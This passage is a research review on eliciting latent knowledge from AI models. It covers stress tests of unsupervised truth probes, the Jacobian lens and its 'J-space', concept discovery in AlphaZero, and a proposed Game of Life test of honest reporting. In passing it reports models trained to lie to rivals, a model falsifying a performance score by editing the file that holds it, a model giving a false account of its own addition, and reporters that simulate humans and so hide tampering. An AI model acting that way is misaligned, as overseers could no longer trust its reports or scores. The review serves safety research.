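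On the questions about misconceptions, the consistency rule revealed some of the answers. For example, one group contains only false answers to a question asking for Europe's biggest city that does not host a national government. The rule treated these answers as either all true or all false, although they contradict one another. If the model recognised one as false, it could mark the rest correctly without knowing anything about them.

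### Stress tests from 2026

The same group then argued that the usual datasets lack three difficulties that real problems are likely to have, and built new datasets that include them (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*).

| Challenge | How the researchers built the test |
|---|---|
| Something is more prominent than truth | They added a professor's opinion, extra punctuation or a change of tense to maths problems, at random. They also used political statements that have both a factual rating and a political leaning, and online comments that may be toxic, sexually explicit or both. |
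| One answer is much more common | They trained on computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and tested whether the method could pick out malicious ones. They also varied the share of correct maths solutions from 0% to 100%. |
| Some questions have no answer the model could know | They mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which a good method should score as neither true nor false. |

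The methods used no information about these difficulties during training. They included CCS, probes trained only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the simple prompting technique. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Adding the professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that these features are less prominent in the model.

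The methods failed more clearly on the political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. The methods trained on easy labels did this too, even though they had learned to recognise true statements about numbers.

Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. CCS did surprisingly well when every maths solution in the training set was wrong, and much worse when every solution was correct. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, only the larger model's easy-label probe succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75, and the smaller model's easy-label probe reached only 0.67.

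No method handled the political values well. The researchers measured what share of the spread in scores came from the maths solutions. A share of 50% means that a method was about equally confident about maths and politics. The share was below 60% for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method. The simple prompting technique marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

### Combining the two approaches

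Canavan and colleagues hoped that two other methods would work better. The first combines the approaches, using the unlabelled data to find which concepts matter in the hard task and the easy labels to identify which of them is truth. In its simplest version, a probe minimises both its CCS loss on the hard questions and its errors on the easy ones. The second method collects 128 or 256 different probes and weights them, either by how often they agree with the rest or by how well they do on the easy questions.

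Some of the weighted collections answered the factual question rather than tracking political leaning, but toxicity still influenced their answers when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. On the computer commands, none of the combined methods did as well for the larger model as using the easy labels alone, so adding unlabelled data apparently made the results worse. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published in March 2026, concludes that "no technique reliably performs well on the 3 challenges".

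They also tried an earlier method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately to weaken distracting features. It did not noticeably help with the professor's opinion.

These results may even overstate how well the methods work. For the purely unsupervised probes, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which direction meant "true". They also chose the layer where CCS had worked best on the original maths problems. On the other hand, they did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and they concede that mixing maths with political values is unrealistic. The models are also small compared with the leading systems of 2026, though nobody has shown that larger models would avoid these problems.

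### Easy labels that fit two rules

Easy-to-hard generalization has the same weakness as the first plan for training the SmartVault's reporter. On easy questions, the truth and the expected answer are the same.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes on models that had learned to tell the truth to an ally and give a rival the opposite answer. One probe was trained only on answers to allies. In the final layer, its AUROC for truth on answers to rivals was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair of true and false statements the wrong way round. It had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which was always the true answer in its training data. Another probe, trained on both allies and rivals with the correct labels, scored 1.000, so the model still represented the truth in a form that a probe could read.

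Adding labels from the difficult cases solved the problem here. It also worked in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where a probe trained on every type of falsehood, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. This remedy isn't available in ELK, because nobody can label the cases that matter.

Transfer from easy questions sometimes works. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on one type of arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, while a probe trained on another type transferred poorly. An overseer would have needed labelled facts to know which of the two to trust. Telling the model to judge whether statements were true generally improved transfer between arithmetic and facts, but the probes still did poorly on harder tasks, where the activations did not cleanly separate true statements from false ones.

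### Knowledge nobody planted, on questions people can answer

These experiments are closer to ELK in one important respect than experiments that give models private facts. The model learned about arithmetic, politics and malicious commands in ordinary training, and holds that knowledge in whatever form training produced. Nobody trained a secret into the model, so a method can't succeed by detecting traces of such training.

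Researchers still need an answer key to score the results. Somebody can check a maths solution, look up a political claim or recognise a command that installs malware. A simulator of a well-informed person would therefore get full marks, as in the experiments with private facts. The test with the professor's opinion can detect only a cruder simulator that repeats a view written in the prompt. The experiments don't cover the most difficult case of ELK, in which nobody can tell whether the answer is right.

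*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is sceptical of trusting a method to generalise past that point. It argues that AI systems' ability to write well may not show that training on easy tasks carries over to vaguer ones, because people can judge writing reliably and so developers have probably trained that skill directly. Human feedback on research that people can't judge would be much less reliable. The paper recommends better ways to evaluate the hard tasks themselves, so that developers can check whether the easy ones are a good substitute.

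There is a reasonable case for relying on the substitutes anyway, because nobody can directly measure success on questions without known answers. One reader of Shrivastava and colleagues' post worried that developers would apply the smallest fix that raised the score on the latest benchmark. A commenter defended stress tests in reply. The commenter would be excited to use a technique wherever a 90% solution helps if it solved 90% of the problem across tests that resembled the real situation, including new tests built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and reality.

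This argument depends largely on the tests being new. If developers adjust a method until professors' opinions no longer affect its results, some other opinion might still affect them. The method would deserve more trust if its results were also unaffected by distractions the developers had never seen. Even then, the evidence would cover only distractions that people can think of and recognise, and a capable model may be able to represent a false but coherent view in some other way. Canavan and colleagues warn that without labels such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

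For now, the disagreement is mostly about what a success would mean, because the methods tested in 2026 did not reliably give true answers even to questions people could already answer.

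## Knowledge learned from examples and never written down

Most of those questions were about things that somebody had already written down, such as arithmetic or the accuracy of political claims. A model can also learn from examples without any text stating what it has learned. Michael and colleagues expected such implicit knowledge to be hard to bring out in a debate, because the debater may have nothing to quote. With other methods, the difficulty seems to depend on how closely the knowledge corresponds to human words. Some models only need to match what they have learned to a familiar name, but a chess program that has never processed a sentence has no words to match it to.

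### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the easier case. They chose five large cities, including Paris, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about each one's distance and direction from other cities, which were called by their real names. One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No statement gave City 50337's real name, and all the named cities were at least 2,000 km away from it. The researchers also made the distances slightly inaccurate so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

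They trained ten models in this way and asked which city each code name stood for. The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked about food eaten there, the models gave the right option an average probability of 57%, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The training data contained only distances and directions.

When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, and had it answer without written reasoning, it essentially failed. They infer that the trained models had probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the cities from them when asked.

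A model can therefore answer a direct question plainly even when its knowledge comes only from scattered examples. GPT-3.5 had already learned the name it had to find, as had the models that inferred a secret word from hints.

A person with a globe could have done the same. One distance places the city on a circle, and three distances usually leave only one possible location. The best-human-inference reporter would therefore identify Paris too, so this experiment cannot distinguish that reporter from a direct translator.

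### Rules that a model can follow but not state

Treutlein and colleagues found larger gaps between what a model could do and what it could state when the hidden fact was a mathematical rule. In one task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, each function named with a meaningless string of letters. It could write a correct definition of most of the simple ones, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with functions that involved both multiplying and adding.

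In another task, each model learned two unnamed functions, for example *x* − 1 and 3*x*, from short lists of numbers that followed one or the other. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when asked in a multiple-choice question which functions had produced the numbers, they did poorly, though better than the baseline.

Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, so the refusals that protected the planted secrets cannot explain the result. The models may have represented both functions in a form they could not use to answer questions. Or they may have predicted the numbers without representing "two functions", in which case they held no answer to elicit. The test scores don't show which explanation is right.

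A model's answers can also contain information that no single answer makes clear. In a third task, models were trained on the results of individual coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias. But those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin, which let the researchers correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. An overseer with only one model and no known coins for comparison would find its answer much harder to interpret.

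GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. In 2024, the researchers called the ability unreliable and doubted that models of the time could use it for the more complex inferences that matter to safety. Both models are now far behind the best systems, so that doubt may not apply to current models.

### The wrong explanation for a sum

A model may also give a right answer and a wrong account of how it got there. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models added numbers along several parallel paths. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units first and carrying the one.

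The model's explanation resembles a human simulator's answer. Someone who saw only the sum and the correct answer would probably assume that the model had carried the one, because that is how people add and how textbooks explain addition. The model gave that same explanation, but researchers could tell it was wrong because they had examined the calculation inside the model.

The resemblance is limited because the model was asked how it did the sum, and its answer to the sum itself was correct. The SmartVault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is there, and narrow ELK does not require the system to explain how it reached its conclusion.

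The addition finding also does not show that the model knew its explanation was false, which Christiano and colleagues require before they count an answer as a clear failure. A network can carry out a calculation without representing the method, much as a cyclist can balance without knowing the physics.

Models do seem to know some things about themselves that an observer would find harder to learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. A model can predict what it will do without being able to describe how it does it, so this result is consistent with the addition finding.

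### Thoughts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate the information that Claude models can report from the rest of their processing. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for patterns in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

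For each layer ℓ, the lens uses a table of numbers, or matrix:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*)

Here, **h**(ℓ, *t*) is the activation at layer ℓ when the model processes word *t*, and **h**(final, *t*′) is the last layer's activation at the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in **h**(ℓ, *t*) would alter **h**(final, *t*′). The researchers average it over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts, because a pattern might lead to a word in one unusual context without being generally connected to that word. They then multiply an activation by *J*ℓ and apply the model's usual final step to get a ranked list of words.

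The logit lens, one of the tools used on the secret-keeping models, applies the final step without this correction. It works badly on earlier layers because they represent information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens works on some of these layers, but its results for roughly the first third of the model are still mostly meaningless.

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of patterns that the lens can read. More precisely, it contains any activation that they can build by adding together a few of the patterns linked to words. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine-tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it.

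### What the J-space contains

The lens often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, its list includes "ERROR". When Claude reads the letters that represent a protein's chemical sequence, the list includes the protein's function. A layperson could not work out the function from the letters, but biologists can check it.

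To find out whether Claude uses these concepts or merely records them, the researchers replaced one with another. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, and Claude answered "8". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", it answered "6". Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China, so several different calculations were using the same representation.

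They also deleted the most active J-space patterns at every point in a text to see what Claude could do without them. Claude still wrote fluently, recognised whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse than a much smaller model at writing summaries and rhyming poetry.

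A third test shows that a model can answer a direct question wrongly while some part of it still uses the correct information. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

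The test shows that an overseer can't assume that a model's answers draw on the same representation as its actions. It doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs naturally, because the researchers caused it. If a SmartVault's predictor had the same mismatch, it could forecast tampered footage correctly using information that never reached the part of the system that answers questions.

### Why a list of words is not a report

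The Jacobian lens could still be useful for catching concealed tampering. In one test, a model could improve a system's performance score honestly or falsify the results, and it chose to falsify them by editing the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, so the researchers did not need the model to admit anything.

But the lens has a separate pattern for each item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Many concepts need several items, and although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for phrases, they say the lens gives only an approximate and incomplete picture of the concepts a model is using. A concept that people have never named would be even harder to find with the lens. If the lens shows nothing suspicious, there may be nothing to find, or the model may have knowledge that no item in its vocabulary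 expresses. A predictor trained only on video and actions might have no vocabulary to apply the lens to.

The lens also shows words rather than complete claims. If it showed "diamond" and "missing", the predictor might have concluded that the diamond was gone, only considered the possibility, or represented what somebody else thinks.

The words the lens shows may represent the model's own view or the user's. In an example from Anthropic, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger. The researchers compared Claude with the version from before it was trained as an assistant. In the assistant, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear while it is reading the message, whereas in the earlier version they appear only once it begins to write a reply. While the earlier version reads, its J-space seems to be modelling the user, who is unaware of the danger. An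 overseer looking for a human simulator would need to know whose view a word represents, and could not tell from the list of words alone.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or language. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and concepts that chess players use. This suggests that an ontology mismatch can be partial even when a system has learned nothing directly from people.

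Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players do not have. The program chooses a move by examining many possible continuations and estimating how good each one is. The researchers used these estimates in place of human labels:

1. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The choice in such positions is likely to depend on something the program learned late in training.
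2. They compared the activations along AlphaZero's preferred continuation with those along worse ones, and looked for a direction that separated the two.
3. They tested whether the concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others.
4. They tested whether the concept was new by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the direction better than activations from grandmasters' games could.

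In step 2, a concept is a vector **v** that satisfies

**v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*)

for every move *t*, where **z**⁺(*t*) is the activation after that move in the preferred continuation and **z**⁻(*t*) is the activation at the same point in a worse one. The vector gives a higher or equal score to the preferred continuation at each move. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

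The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%. Students trained on positions showing a particular concept improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The vectors therefore seem to contain useful information, at least for another version of the same program.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

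The researchers then tried to teach 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
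| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose. Players normally avoid such an exchange, and the grandmaster missed the idea.

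Chess has an advantage over most of the experiments with private facts because the correct answer does not depend on what an expert believes. A reporter that imitated this grandmaster would recommend e3, while one that used AlphaZero's knowledge would recommend g5. Researchers could compare the two moves by playing on from each or evaluating them with another strong chess program.

A match with AlphaZero's move is weaker evidence that a player has learned the intended concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may simply have prompted the players to look for complicated, unnatural moves, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers call it a proof of concept, which fits the uneven results and small numbers.

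The concepts also remained hard to describe. The grandmasters never received names for them, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture them fully. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as AlphaZero had, and gained some ability to recognise the right kind of move. A SmartVault owner who learned this way might get better at spotting suspicious plans without ever receiving an answer about the diamond.

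This is closer to the original report's strategy of using AI to improve human understanding than to training an honest reporter. Like that strategy, it takes a lot of human effort. Each player spent considerable time on 36 to 48 puzzles to study three or four concepts, and AlphaZero may have many more. The study did not ask AlphaZero any questions or train it on human answers, so it did not test whether such training produces a direct translator or a human simulator.

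The researchers' method for finding concepts may be more directly relevant. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post about the study, connects the method to Burns's case for using unsupervised methods on superhuman systems. Comparing good and bad continuations serves a similar purpose to comparing "yes" and "no" in contrast-consistent search. In chess, though, researchers can independently check whether one continuation is better than another.

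### A test in the Game of Life

A test of honest reporting would need a system with more knowledge than people, questions in human terms, and correct answers that don't come from human judgement. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a post based on a week's work with Christiano before the original ELK report, describes a world that could provide all three.

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Under these rules, a block of four live cells never changes, while a glider, a pattern of five, moves diagonally across the grid.

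The board is divided into squares 10 million cells wide and 10 million high, and the imagined human sees only how many cells are alive in each square. The human thinks in terms of "still life" (which does not change), "soup" (which changes unpredictably), and gliders. The human also has rough rules about them, for example that soup sometimes produces gliders.

The AI receives the same counts but learns the true rules of the game and reasons about individual cells. Humans supply the training answers after seeing what happened. A typical question is whether an area will be soup or still life in 100 frames. The human's rough rules don't predict the future well enough to answer it, so training pushes the AI to learn a better model of the world.

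The AI could then translate its knowledge of the cells directly into "soup" or "still life", or it could use the cells to predict the counts and work out what a human would conclude from the counts. The second method may be simpler to learn because it uses only the two models of the world that the AI already needs.

### The case that separates the two reporters

The two methods give different answers about a soup whose cell count stays constant. The soup keeps changing, but it looks like a still life to the human.

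A smaller example shows how a count can miss change. A blinker is a row of three live cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. Four blinkers contain 12 live cells, and so do three blocks, which never change, so someone who saw only the number 12 could not tell that the blinkers were moving.

The table shows what each reporter would say about an area.

| What is in the area | What the human sees | Direct translator | Human simulator |
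|---|---|---|---|
| Still life | A constant count | Still life | Still life |
| Ordinary soup | A changing count | Soup | Soup |
| Soup that regulates its count | A constant count | Soup | Still life |

Experimenters would train the reporter on the first two kinds of area and test it on the third. They could read the right answer from the full board, just as a programmer could inspect the Python vault. If the reporter answered "soup", it would be using knowledge that the human lacked. If it answered "still life" while the predictor represented the soup correctly, it would be behaving like a human simulator.

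The post also describes a counterpart to the stolen diamond. The human builds thick walls of still life to protect a glider whose path will settle an important question. An adversary turns part of one wall into self-regulating soup, which can get past the wall and change the glider's path. The human sees no damage to the wall and trusts the result.

In this world, the experimenters could write the human's rules as a program and calculate the best conclusion those rules allow, which nobody can do for a real person. If the rules did not cover self-regulating soup, even the best-human-inference reporter would answer "still life", so the test could separate it from the direct translator, which experiments with private facts cannot do. A network trained only on the game would also have read no human writing from which it could learn what the experimenters themselves knew.

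### What an experiment would have to establish

The test requires the predictor to have knowledge of the hidden soup. If it sees only the total for a huge square, it may be unable to infer which pattern is there, and a wrong answer would then reflect ignorance rather than simulating the human. The experimenters would need cases where someone who knew the true rules could identify the pattern from earlier or later counts. They could check that the predictor forecast those counts better than the human's rules did. Showing the predictor every cell would be easier, but that would make this another test in which the human merely lacks information.

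They would also need a way to train the translation without teaching it the human's mistakes. One idea in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* is to require consistency over time. Let *s*′ be the AI's full board, *C* the translation into human terms, *P*′ the game's true rules and *P* the human's rules. The requirement is

*P*(*C*(*s*′)) = *C*(*P*′(*s*′))

This means that translating the board and then applying the human's rules should give the same result as applying the true rules and then translating. But a translator that describes every board as empty meets this requirement perfectly, because an empty board stays empty under the human's rules. As with contrast-consistent search, answers can be consistent with one another without being true.

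Penalising answers that the human finds implausible would not solve this. Some patterns in the game, called glider guns, produce gliders indefinitely, but the human does not know about them and thinks soup produces gliders only by chance. An honest translator might have to report that a billion gliders are about to emerge, which the human would consider almost impossible.

The post reports no experiment. Its full board has 10²⁰ cells, so a practical version would have to be much smaller, and someone would have to build patterns that look still to the simulated human while changing underneath. The author notes that the human in this game watches from outside, while real people and cameras are part of the world the AI is predicting, and expects this difference to make the real problem harder.
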